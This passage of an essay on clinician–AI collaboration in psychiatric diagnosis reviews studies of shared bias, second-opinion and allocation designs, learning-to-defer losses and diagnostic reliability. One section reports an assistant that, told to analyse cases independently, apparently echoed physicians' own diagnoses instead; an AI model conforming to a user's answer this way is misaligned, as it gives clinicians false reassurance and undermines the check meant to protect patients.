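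The researchers compared four language models with 232 mental health professionals from an earlier experiment. Most of the professionals were clinical psychologists or social workers, and they averaged 15 years of experience. Each read two short vignettes, one about a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and one about a person with a substance use disorder. One of the two people had also been in a serious car accident or been sexually assaulted by a coworker. The event always came after the main symptoms began, and neither vignette contained enough evidence to diagnose PTSD.

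The researchers tested Llama 3.0, ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet in January 2025, giving each model every version of the task 20 times. All four models are now old, and two were small, cheap versions even then.

Professionals and models showed a similar bias when they rated the likelihood of each disorder from 1 to 7. When the vignette described a person with OCD who had been sexually assaulted, professionals rated PTSD at 5.8 on average and models rated it at 5.7. The models rated PTSD at about 1 when the vignette included no trauma.

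The professionals and the models diverged when they had to choose one diagnosis. For the same vignette, 46% of professionals chose OCD, the correct diagnosis, and 42% chose PTSD. The models chose OCD in 91% of their answers and PTSD in 9%. Llama gave all of the models' PTSD answers, in 15 of its 40 attempts, and the other three models always chose OCD.

Using any of those three models for second opinions would have caught the professionals' mistakes on this vignette, because each mistake would have produced a disagreement. Llama would have been much less useful. If a professional's answer is paired at random with one of Llama's, the two agree about 44% of the time, and more than a third of those agreements are on the wrong diagnosis, PTSD. Wislocki and colleagues therefore show that people and models can share a bias, but that the overlap varies greatly between models. The overlap also depends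 on the question asked, since a model that wrongly rates PTSD as likely may still put OCD first.

The vignettes were brief and had answers fixed in advance, so the study cannot show how often such errors coincide in a clinic. Ms A's drinking could have a similar effect to the trauma in the vignettes. It is conspicuous and suggests a diagnosis, so both her clinician and the assistant might choose a substance-induced disorder without checking whether her low mood came first.

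### A trial of both orders

The most direct test of the second-opinion arrangement comes from general medicine. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 physicians in the United States, 39 of them still in specialist training. Nearly all worked in internal medicine. They had an hour to complete up to six vignettes based on real patients, with the history, examination and test results supplied. The assistant was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with a clinician.

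The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to one of two orders:

- **Assistant second.** The physician diagnosed the case using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the vignette and their own answers into the assistant. The assistant gave its analysis, and the physician either revised or kept the original answers.
- **Assistant first.** The physician pasted in the vignette at the start and could read the assistant's analysis before answering.

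The assistant also wrote a synthesis, a table of the candidate diagnoses that showed whether each came from the physician, the assistant or both, and summarised the evidence for and against it. In the assistant-second group, the synthesis followed the assistant's analysis automatically, while in the other group it was optional. The physician could then question the assistant about any of it.

Two physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where they came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A score of 85% therefore does not mean that a physician diagnosed 85% of patients correctly.

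Physicians scored 85% on average when the assistant went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of assistant second to 7.6 in favour of assistant first), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the assistant-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary result, but it does not support the idea that physicians do better if they commit to their own answer first.

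The 75% is the average of the first answers from the assistant-second group. Those physicians therefore had a second look at each case as well as the assistant's opinion, so some of their improvement may have come from thinking again. A group that reconsidered its answers without help would have separated the two effects.

In the assistant-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the assistant gave its opinion, and fell in 12. Eight of the 52 rose from zero to the maximum of four points. Of the 12 that fell, 11 lost one point and one lost two. A lost point might mean a less specific diagnosis or a poorly chosen test. Everett and colleagues point out that judging safety would require knowing how severe such errors are and how likely they are to harm a patient.

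The paper gives the assistant's score when working alone as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. It does not explain the difference, which also appears in the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). The 87% is probably the mean and the 90% a rounded median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%. The physicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. It is based on only 30 answers, five for each vignette, and does not differ significantly from the physicians' scores with the assistant. The trial therefore found no complementarity, since physicians with the assistant did not do better than the assistant alone.

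Everett and colleagues attribute the physicians' gains to the assistant's design. The earlier trial that Sánchez describes used the same vignettes and found almost no benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But it tested different physicians, about a third of whom had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new trial. Neither trial randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary or the customised version, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

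The results only partly apply to psychiatry. The physicians and the assistant received the same complete set of facts in the vignettes, whereas Ms A's clinician and an assistant that interviewed her separately might collect different ones. Different facts could make their errors more independent, but would also make it harder to tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about what the facts meant.

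### When one opinion contaminates the other

In the assistant-second group, the assistant received the vignette and the physician's answers together, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. The researcher who ran the sessions suspected that it was not doing so, and the team checked a sample of 58 cases, half from each group.

When the assistant had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its own list contained all of them in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list was compared with that of a physician who had judged the same vignette, and it contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the team chose this analysis after noticing the problem and the sample came from only two vignettes, but the gap between 48% and 3% is too large to dismiss.

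This is an example of conformity, which can also affect a longer conversation with an assistant. It made agreement nearly useless as a check, because a physician who saw all three of their diagnoses on the list would feel reassured, although the assistant might have copied them. It does not prove that the assistant's lists became less accurate, since each had five places and could include two diagnoses besides the physician's three.

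To keep the two opinions independent, the software can send the case to the assistant without the clinician's answer, store the result, and reveal it only after the clinician has recorded a diagnosis. Telling the assistant to ignore an answer it has read is not enough. Everett and colleagues found that the assistant could give different diagnoses for the same vignette, so a service would also have to allow for chance. Running each case several times would show whether a disagreement with the clinician persists.

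The clinician's opinion can lose its independence too. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult endocrinology cases from published reports. Five junior specialists used PULSE serially, diagnosing each case alone and then revising their answers after seeing PULSE's. Another three junior specialists and three residents (doctors in training) used it concurrently, with its output visible from the start.

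PULSE put the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents working alone. Accuracy was similar in the serial and concurrent groups. After seeing PULSE's answers, the serial group ranged from 48% to 56%. In the concurrent group, the specialists ranged from 45% to 60% and the residents from 49% to 62%.

The groups differed more in how closely they followed PULSE. Doctors in the serial group gave final answers that matched PULSE's more closely, even though they had already committed themselves to a diagnosis. The correlation between a doctor's first-choice diagnoses and PULSE's was 0.72 to 0.88 in the serial group and 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent group. Either the doctor or PULSE was right, but not both, in 6% to 15% of cases in the serial group and 12% to 37% in the concurrent group.

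Huang and colleagues suggest that advice pulls doctors towards agreement when it arrives after they have formed an opinion. Doctors may also take a request to revise an answer as a sign that it needs revising. The comparison is too weak to decide between these explanations, or to show that the order caused the difference. The groups were very small and contained different doctors, and only the concurrent group included residents.

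Once a clinician revises a diagnosis after seeing the assistant's answer, it is no longer independent. A rule like Kempt and Nagel's should therefore compare the two original answers. If it used the clinician's revised answer instead, many disagreements would disappear before another psychiatrist heard about them.

When clinicians give their diagnosis before seeing the assistant's, the service has two separate judgments to compare and a record of how well its clinicians diagnose without help. This is a better reason for the order than accuracy, because the evidence does not show that going first makes clinicians more accurate. Going first may add only a little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went first took about 11 and a half minutes per case, roughly a minute longer than the others.

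### Settling a disagreement

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, criticise the assumption that another physician can usually resolve a disagreement between a clinician and an AI system. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. Consulting a second doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might propose a third option. The second doctor might also share the first one's biases.

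Delay is a smaller problem for Ms A, because her diagnosis can probably wait a few days, although any risk of suicide would need attention at once. A more serious problem is that another psychiatrist might give a third answer, since psychiatrists often disagree. If the clinician had chosen major depression and the assistant bipolar II disorder, the other psychiatrist might settle on a substance-induced disorder.

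Pozzi and colleagues also argue that a disagreement can be useful even when neither side's view prevails. In their example, the doctor might choose a short course of treatment that neither side had first proposed. A diagnosis leaves less room for compromise, since Ms A either has had a hypomanic episode or has not. But her clinician can change the stated certainty by recording "major depression, provisional" with a note that bipolar II disorder remains possible.

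A service could use another model as the third judge, which would be quick and cheap. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach with eight current models on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model wrote opinions in the roles of several specialists, then combined them over rounds of review. In the version with a structured format, the combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria compared, including factual accuracy and coherent reasoning.

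A second model would still be a poor replacement for a second psychiatrist. In each of these discussions, one model played all the specialists, so they could easily share its errors. Bokov and colleagues warn against treating consensus as proof of quality. They had another language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, grade the reports, and they did not test whether the reports improved any clinician's decision. But the combined reports could help a clinician identify what the disagreement is about.

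For Ms A, the most useful first step would be to find out whether her clinician and the assistant relied on the same facts. If the assistant chose bipolar II disorder because of the sister's story, and the clinician had not heard it, a phone call might resolve the disagreement. If both had the story but interpreted it differently, another psychiatrist could help, provided they assessed Ms A before reading either answer.

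Referring these disagreements to another psychiatrist would take a great deal of psychiatrists' time. In the example of 1,000 patients, the clinician and the assistant disagree about 400 if their errors are independent and 250 if they share errors. Independence makes agreement more trustworthy, but it also means more patients have to see another psychiatrist, and many services have too few psychiatrists to see every patient once.

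## The case for assigning each patient to the more reliable judge

When a service assigns each patient to either the clinician or the assistant, most patients need one opinion instead of two, and no other psychiatrist has to settle disagreements. The arrangement assumes that a machine should sometimes decide without clinicians because it would decide better, a claim many clinicians dislike. Psychologists were already having this argument about short formulas in the 1950s.

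### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of drawing a conclusion from information about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines both. In the clinical method, someone thinks the information over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure turns the information into an answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the mechanical method did at least as well in all but one.

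Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the argument in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). Among their examples was a rule Lewis Goldberg had devised to distinguish psychosis from neurosis, an older term for disorders such as anxiety in which patients can still tell what is real. The rule added a patient's scores on three scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and subtracted the scores on two others. A total of 45 or more indicated psychosis. In a test on 861 patients, the rule was right 70% of the time. The 29 clinicians who read the same scores averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%. When clinicians could see the rule's answer and overrule it, they improved a little, but each would have done better by always following the rule.

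Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither method was clearly better. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which is the main source of evidence in psychiatry.

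These studies compared ways of combining information already collected, so they do not show that a formula can take a history, and some of the formulas used clinicians' ratings. They also give less support to a language-model assistant than to a prediction model. Goldberg's rule always gave the same answer for the same scores, and researchers had fitted it to patients' recorded diagnoses. An assistant's answer can change with the wording of the notes, and it may not have been tested on patients like those in the clinic. The old research does show that experience alone is not enough reason to assume a clinician is more accurate.

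### The broken leg

Meehl himself described an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this, but warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula because it is easy to verify, too rare for the formula to have included, and certain to keep the professor at home. The sister's memory of Ms A's unusual week is a weaker reason. An assistant given only Ms A's account could not have considered the week, but nobody has verified the sister's story, which could fit hypomania, mania or heavy drinking. Ms A's clinician could give the assistant the sister's account and see whether its answer changes. A clinician could not do this with a formula that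 had no place for such a fact, so this argument for letting the clinician overrule is weaker for an assistant than for a formula.

Clinicians have also objected that group statistics do not apply to an individual. Grove and Meehl reject this, and they seem right. A patient choosing between two operations would want to know each one's survival rate, even though the patient will have only one. A clinician's judgement about Ms A also draws on what happened to earlier patients, but the clinician remembers them selectively.

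A better objection is that many studies gave clinicians only a file, so they couldn't ask further questions. Psychiatrists can reasonably say that this removes much of their skill. That is a reason to let clinicians collect the evidence, but it doesn't show that they should also combine it, particularly as interviews seem to have widened the formulas' lead.

Goldberg's example is also limited because it judged accuracy against the patient's discharge diagnosis, which other clinicians had made. The rule predicted those diagnoses better than clinicians who had only the questionnaire did, but it could have reproduced any mistakes the diagnoses shared.

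### The argument for today's models

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make a bold version of this argument. They predict that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians or physicians working with AI. They limit the claim to cognitive work such as taking a history, listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. They also argue that a physician who stays involved to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse.

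Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises evidence for assigning each patient to the more reliable judge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 of those cases. In another, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, although the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. The essay also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were more accurate, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

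The meta-analysis supports assigning each patient to the more reliable judge more than it supports the essay's prediction about AI alone. It implies that a service should find out whether clinicians or AI are better at each task before deciding whether to combine them. It does not show that AI is better at psychiatric diagnosis, and none of the studies Medical Economics describes is about psychiatry. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few studies since 2024 found physicians equal to or better than AI. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

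A clinician who is better than the assistant on average may still be worse with one group of patients, and a service could then benefit from letting the assistant diagnose that group.

### When to pass a case on

Computer scientists study this choice as "learning to defer". A system either gives its own answer or passes the case to an expert, who may be a person or another model. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In the version in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the system loses one point for a wrong answer. If it passes the case on, the points it loses depend on the expert and the case.

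Counting every mistake as one point suits an exam better than a clinic, where a missed disorder and a false diagnosis do different harm. For a single disorder, the expected loss from giving the case to a judge is

**L(judge, x) = m × P(missed | x) + f × P(false | x)**

Here x is what the service knows about the patient when it assigns the case. P(missed | x) is the probability that such a patient has the disorder and the judge fails to diagnose it, and P(false | x) is the probability that the patient does not have the disorder and the judge diagnoses it. A missed diagnosis costs m and a false one costs f. The service sends the case to the assistant only if L(assistant, x) is lower than L(clinician, x). It can also add each judge's fee, including the cost of the clinician's time, to that judge's L before comparing them.

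Suppose that among 100 patients with depression, the clinician would miss eight cases of bipolar II disorder and falsely diagnose it in four patients, while the assistant would miss four cases and falsely diagnose it in ten. If all mistakes are equally bad, the clinician should decide, because the clinician makes 12 mistakes and the assistant makes 14. But if a missed case does three times as much harm as a false diagnosis, the assistant should decide, because the clinician's total harm is 28 (8 × 3 + 4) and the assistant's is 22 (4 × 3 + 10). With these error counts, the assistant is the better choice whenever a missed case does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false diagnosis.

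Measuring accuracy cannot settle that ratio. A missed diagnosis may leave a patient on an unsuitable antidepressant for years, while a false diagnosis may lead someone to take an antipsychotic and endure its side effects unnecessarily. Patients, clinicians and health services may weigh these harms differently, and whoever sets m and f partly determines patients' diagnoses in advance.

The best choice may also be to withhold a diagnosis for now. The expected loss from waiting includes the harm from delay and from any mistakes that remain afterwards. If this is lower than both judges' expected losses, neither should make a diagnosis yet. Withholding differs from deferral because passing Ms A to a psychiatrist will not help if the missing fact is how she feels after three weeks without alcohol.

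Difficulty alone is a poor reason to pass a case to a clinician. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. A history with unclear dates may be as hard for the clinician as for the assistant. It makes more sense to pass on a case in which the patient's flat expression contradicts a cheerful account, because a clinician in the room can see the contradiction.

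More evidence can change who the better judge is. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and a source of advice for that expert. An expert who would otherwise be a worse choice can become the best one if the advice reduces that expert's expected loss by more than the fee for the advice plus the gap with the other experts. For Ms A, the source could be a call to her sister. The clinician might be no better than the assistant before the call but clearly better after it, so a rule that compared them only on the existing notes would assign Ms A to the wrong judge.

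### An example with 100 referrals

Suppose a service receives 100 referrals and all mistakes are equally serious. Sixty cases are clear-cut, and the assistant diagnoses 90% of them correctly and the clinician 85%. The other 40 are ambiguous, and the clinician diagnoses 70% of them correctly and the assistant 55%.

| Who decides | Plain cases right (of 60) | Ambiguous cases right (of 40) | Total right |
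|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides all | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| Assistant decides all | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Perfect allocation | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| 20 ambiguous cases go to the assistant by mistake | 54 | 25 | 79 |

Perfect allocation gives three more correct diagnoses per 100 patients than the clinician alone, but the gain disappears if the service mistakes half of the ambiguous cases for plain ones. The assistant is five percentage points better than the clinician on plain cases and 15 points worse on ambiguous ones, so each ambiguous case sent to it by mistake cancels the benefit of three plain ones. Allocation therefore beats the clinician alone only if more than three-quarters of the cases sent to the assistant are plain.

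Perfect allocation here means sorting every case into the right group, without knowing which judge will be right about each patient. If the judges' errors were independent, at least one judge would be right in about 94 of the 100 cases. Sorting by type gets 82 right. A second-opinion arrangement is meant to recover some of the remaining 12, but it requires two judgments on every patient.

Allocation may help more by saving the clinician time than by using the assistant's slightly better judgement on plain cases. With 60 fewer patients to diagnose, the clinician could spend longer with the other 40. If this raised the clinician's accuracy on ambiguous cases from 70% to 75%, the total number of correct diagnoses would rise to 84. But the clinician would lose practice with plain cases, and might become worse at noticing what makes a case unusual.

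### Four groups of tasks

A service can divide up the work of diagnosis instead of assigning a whole patient to one judge. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026, *NEJM AI*) propose four zones for this work, and one consideration in their framework is whether clinicians and AI make different errors.

In general medicine, a less accurate judge can still catch some of the better judge's errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared individual physicians with several language models on written cases. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Physicians had listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed.

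Psychiatric tasks fall into four groups when we combine this consideration with the question of who is more reliable. No study has measured all four, so the table places them according to what information each judge has.

| | The judges make different errors | The judges make mostly the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant probably more reliable** | Listing candidate diagnoses from a full history | Checking recorded symptoms against the counts and durations in DSM-5-TR |
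| **Clinician probably more reliable** | Weighing a relative's account, or a history obscured by alcohol | Observing expression, tremor or the smell of alcohol |

A list of candidate diagnoses benefits from both judges, because either may suggest a disorder that the other missed. But the assistant is less likely than a clinician to miscount recorded symptoms, and a clinician who repeated the count from the same notes would rarely find a new error. The service could leave the counting to the assistant and check a sample of its counts.

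The clinician should decide how far to trust Ms A's sister, but the assistant could point out that the dates of the drinking and the low mood do not match. An assistant that reads only text depends on the clinician's notes for observations of the patient, so it repeats the clinician's mistakes and may make new ones.

These placements could change. An assistant that analysed video might become useful for observation, and a poorly taken history could make even a symptom count unreliable. A sensible service would test each placement before relying on it, starting with symptom counting because its answers are easiest to check.

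### A system that can withhold a diagnosis

Allocation is safer if an assistant can recognise cases that it should not diagnose. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested this in psychiatric interviews. Their system, PsyCIDRA, has two parts, both of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in the main tests. The first interviews the person by text and keeps private notes on the evidence, unresolved points and what to ask next. The second reads only the finished transcript. It records each finding as present, denied, unclear or not assessed, compares possible diagnoses, and gives up to three ranked hypotheses with ICD-11 codes. It should leave the list empty if the transcript does not meaningfully support any disorder.

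The researchers compared PsyCIDRA with the same model given simpler instructions and no special tools, first on simulated patients built from real psychiatric records. On 81 cases held back during development, PsyCIDRA ranked the recorded diagnosis first in 60.5% and the simpler setup did so in 51.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2 points worse to 19 points better). On the 53 cases used during development, the figures had been 83% and 74%. The later cases included a wider range of disorders, which may explain part of the fall. A service that set its allocation rule from the earlier figures would have trusted either system too much.

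The researchers then analysed Persian-language interviews with 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Without seeing the systems' reports, two certified psychologists judged each transcript separately, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. They proposed a diagnosis for 43 people and withheld one for the other 58, either because the evidence was insufficient or because the person's account did not meet the criteria for a disorder.

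Both systems produced reports on all 101 transcripts, so this comparison tests how they read an interview, not how they conduct one.

| | PsyCIDRA's diagnostic part | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld when the experts withheld (of 58) | 39 | 27 |
| Proposed a diagnosis when the experts did (of 43) | 42 | 43 |
| Agreed with the experts on whether to propose one (of 101) | 81 | 70 |
| Ranked the experts' main diagnosis first (of 43) | 29 | 26 |

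PsyCIDRA agreed with the experts more often about whether to propose a diagnosis, by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 18). In 19 of the 20 cases where it disagreed with them, it proposed a diagnosis and the experts withheld one. In 13 of those 19, its first hypothesis was adjustment disorder, a distressed reaction to a stressful event. The improvement in choosing the right diagnosis was small enough to be due to chance.

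These results are promising for a system that refers doubtful cases to a clinician, but they do not justify letting it decide the others. PsyCIDRA proposed a diagnosis for 61 people, and its first choice matched the experts' for only 29 of them, or 48%. Some of the other 32 were near misses. In 14 of the 19 cases where the experts withheld a diagnosis, at least one expert had considered PsyCIDRA's first choice but not found enough support for it. These near misses still matter because a diagnostic record has to distinguish a possible diagnosis from an established one.

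The experts are an imperfect standard too. Their original judgments differed on 21 of the 101 transcripts, and 13 of these disagreements were about whether to propose a diagnosis at all. They also had only the transcripts, so if the interviewer never asked about a past period of high energy, the experts and the system could agree while both lacking that information. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that nobody interviewed the volunteers independently, spoke to relatives or followed them over time.

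The psychologists rated the interviewer lower than plain prompting for exploring physical illness, substance use and bodily symptoms (3.04 against 3.57 out of five), though most of the difference came from one of the two reviewers. This weakness would be serious for Ms A, because a system that asked too little about alcohol could treat the evidence for major depression as sufficient and give that diagnosis when it should have withheld one.

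### Knowing who is more reliable

An allocation rule needs reliable estimates of each judge's accuracy on each type of patient, and these are expensive to obtain. A study with separate groups would need nearly 700 patients for each judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 85% accuracy on plain cases. The service would need more patients for every other type it wanted to distinguish. Mohammadi and colleagues had only one volunteer for whom the experts' main diagnosis was ADHD, and in their simulations PsyCIDRA's accuracy varied widely between disorders. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) counts the cost of finding out how well each expert performs, which the usual calculation leaves out.

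The figures also go out of date. Developers replace models within months, but studying diagnoses takes much longer because they may change over years. A service that updated its assistant would need to test the new version before relying on the old rule.

Assigning each patient to the more reliable judge can make it harder to test later which judge is more reliable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* distinguishes settings in which the system learns how every option would have performed from those in which it learns only about the option it chose. A clinic is usually in the second kind of setting. Once the assistant diagnoses all the plain cases, nobody finds out how the clinician would have done with them, and a decline in either judge's relative performance could go unnoticed. To detect such a decline, the service could keep sending a random sample of cases to both.

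Radiology has gone further in trying to sort cases. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) reports a proposal for several working models, including one in which an AI system would clear normal images. The researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argues that radiologists who share every decision are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* describes how to divide images into "safe zones", where the AI's results are reliable, and a grey zone between them. Radiologists were least accurate on the images that the AI was most confident were low-risk, because they often flagged harmless ones as suspicious. Assigning those images to the AI could prevent some of these false alarms.

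This would be harder in psychiatry, because a service would have to draw its zones using diagnoses that clinicians dispute, whereas the radiology researchers could check each zone against a reference diagnosis. The assistant's stated confidence might help if it reflects how often the assistant is right, but PsyCIDRA did not report high confidence in its first hypothesis for any of the 101 volunteers.

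The service also has to sort patients before it knows what is wrong with them. A referral letter that mentions only eight weeks of low mood would make Ms A look like a plain case. Her drinking and her sister's story make her case ambiguous, but someone has to discover them first. Under a more cautious rule, the service would treat no case as plain until it had asked about alcohol, past mania and physical illness and, if the patient agreed, contacted a relative. This would prevent some mistakes but use some of the time that allocation was meant to save.

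### Patients who object

A patient might not want a diagnosis from an assistant, even a more accurate one. Robert Wachter predicts in *A Giant Leap* that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", a prediction that Emanuel and his co-authors quote and disagree with. Patients assigned to the assistant could reasonably suspect that the service is saving money. The service would find it harder to answer that suspicion if it could not show that the assistant was at least as accurate as a clinician for people like them.

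Some people may also find the interview upsetting. Of the 80 volunteers in the Iranian study who answered questions about both comfort and distress, 15 agreed that they felt more distressed after the conversation, although 11 of those 15 also said they had felt comfortable discussing personal matters. The researchers did not measure distress beforehand or compare the systems with a human interviewer, so the systems may not have caused the increase.

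Letting patients refuse the assistant would reduce accuracy only slightly. In the example of 100 referrals, if 15 of the 60 patients with plain cases chose the clinician instead, the service would expect to make fewer than one additional mistake. Even if all 60 refused, the service would be as accurate as it was with the clinician deciding every case. The larger drawback would be the extra work for the clinician, and a service with long waiting lists might be tempted to make refusal difficult.

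A patient with an ambiguous case might prefer the assistant, perhaps because a clinician has dismissed their symptoms before. Granting that request would be harder to defend in the example, because the assistant is right about only 55% of such patients. The service could let the assistant interview the patient and have a clinician read the interview and make the diagnosis. The patient could then talk to the assistant while the more reliable judge still made the decision.

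## How accurate clinicians and assistants are when the standard is disputed

All three arrangements depend on whether the clinician or the assistant is more often right. Allocation uses this comparison directly, a second-opinion service needs it to settle disagreements, and an adviser that is usually wrong isn't worth consulting. Researchers measure accuracy against a reference standard, which in psychiatry is nearly always the opinion of other clinicians. Those clinicians may disagree, so a model's score is hard to interpret unless readers know how often they do.

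### How often clinicians agree

Inter-rater reliability is how far clinicians who assess the same patient reach the same conclusion. The simplest measure is the percentage of patients they agree on, but two clinicians who handed out diagnoses at random would also agree on some patients. Kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two psychiatrists assess the same 100 patients, looking for one common disorder and one rare one.

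| | Common disorder | Rare disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnose it | 35 | 5 |
| Only the first psychiatrist does | 15 | 5 |
| Only the second psychiatrist does | 15 | 5 |
| Neither does | 35 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Two psychiatrists assess the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses the rare disorder in 10 of them. They agree on 90% of the patients, but they would agree on 82% by chance alone, with both diagnosing the disorder in one patient and both ruling it out in 81. Of the 15 patients whom at least one psychiatrist diagnosed with the disorder, both diagnosed it in five.

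Bowthorpe (2026), in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study*, reports that some of the 11 language models tested identified people at high risk of psychosis from interview transcripts with about 80% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the interviewees were at risk. If four in five were not, a program that never flagged anyone would also be 80% accurate.

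The American Psychiatric Association measured kappa for DSM-5 diagnoses in US and Canadian field trials published in 2013. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for PTSD, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder, 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. Of these diagnoses, clinicians agreed least about the last two, which are among the most common in psychiatry, and one of them is a candidate for Ms A.

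Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, objected when the DSM-5 team proposed to treat a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 as acceptable in these trials. Psychiatrists had previously called that range poor. Helena Kraemer and others on the team argued that many diagnoses elsewhere in medicine do no better. They also pointed out that earlier trials had often selected patients carefully or had both clinicians judge the same interview, both of which raise agreement. In separate interviews, the patient may tell the two clinicians different things.

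These replies explain why the new figures were lower than the old ones, but they don't make a kappa of 0.28 more useful to a patient whose treatment depends on the diagnosis. Separate interviews are also closer to what happens when a patient sees a new psychiatrist.

### Why agreement doesn't establish accuracy

Reliability is how often clinicians agree on a diagnosis, while validity is whether the diagnosis matches the disorder the patient has. Two psychiatrists can make the same error, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. But frequent disagreement limits accuracy, because two clinicians who give different diagnoses can't both be right.

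For the common disorder in the table, 70% agreement means that each psychiatrist is right about 82% of the time, if the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If a study used one of them as the reference standard, an assistant that diagnosed every patient correctly would score only about 82%. An assistant that matched all of that psychiatrist's diagnoses, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

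Researchers can improve the standard by asking several experts to reach a consensus, although experts who trained together may make the same mistakes. In 1983, Spitzer proposed a more demanding standard in which experts follow a patient over time and use all available information, including relatives' accounts. For Ms A, this could mean waiting years to see whether she has another episode. Few developers of language models would wait that long, so most studies use a quicker standard.

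### Rating symptoms in the Mannheim study

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of clinicians and models. It tested how they rate symptoms, the step before diagnosis. In Mannheim, Germany, clinicians and models used the AMDP system, a list of 100 defined symptoms widely used in German-speaking psychiatry. They marked each symptom as present, absent or "not assessable", meaning the interview did not give enough information to decide.

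One trained performer played a patient with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia. The performer improvised in German during interviews with psychiatrists, which lasted 24 to 33 minutes each. Three senior psychiatrists who teach the AMDP system set the reference standard. They rated the video of each interview independently, then discussed it until they agreed on every symptom, which took about three hours per video.

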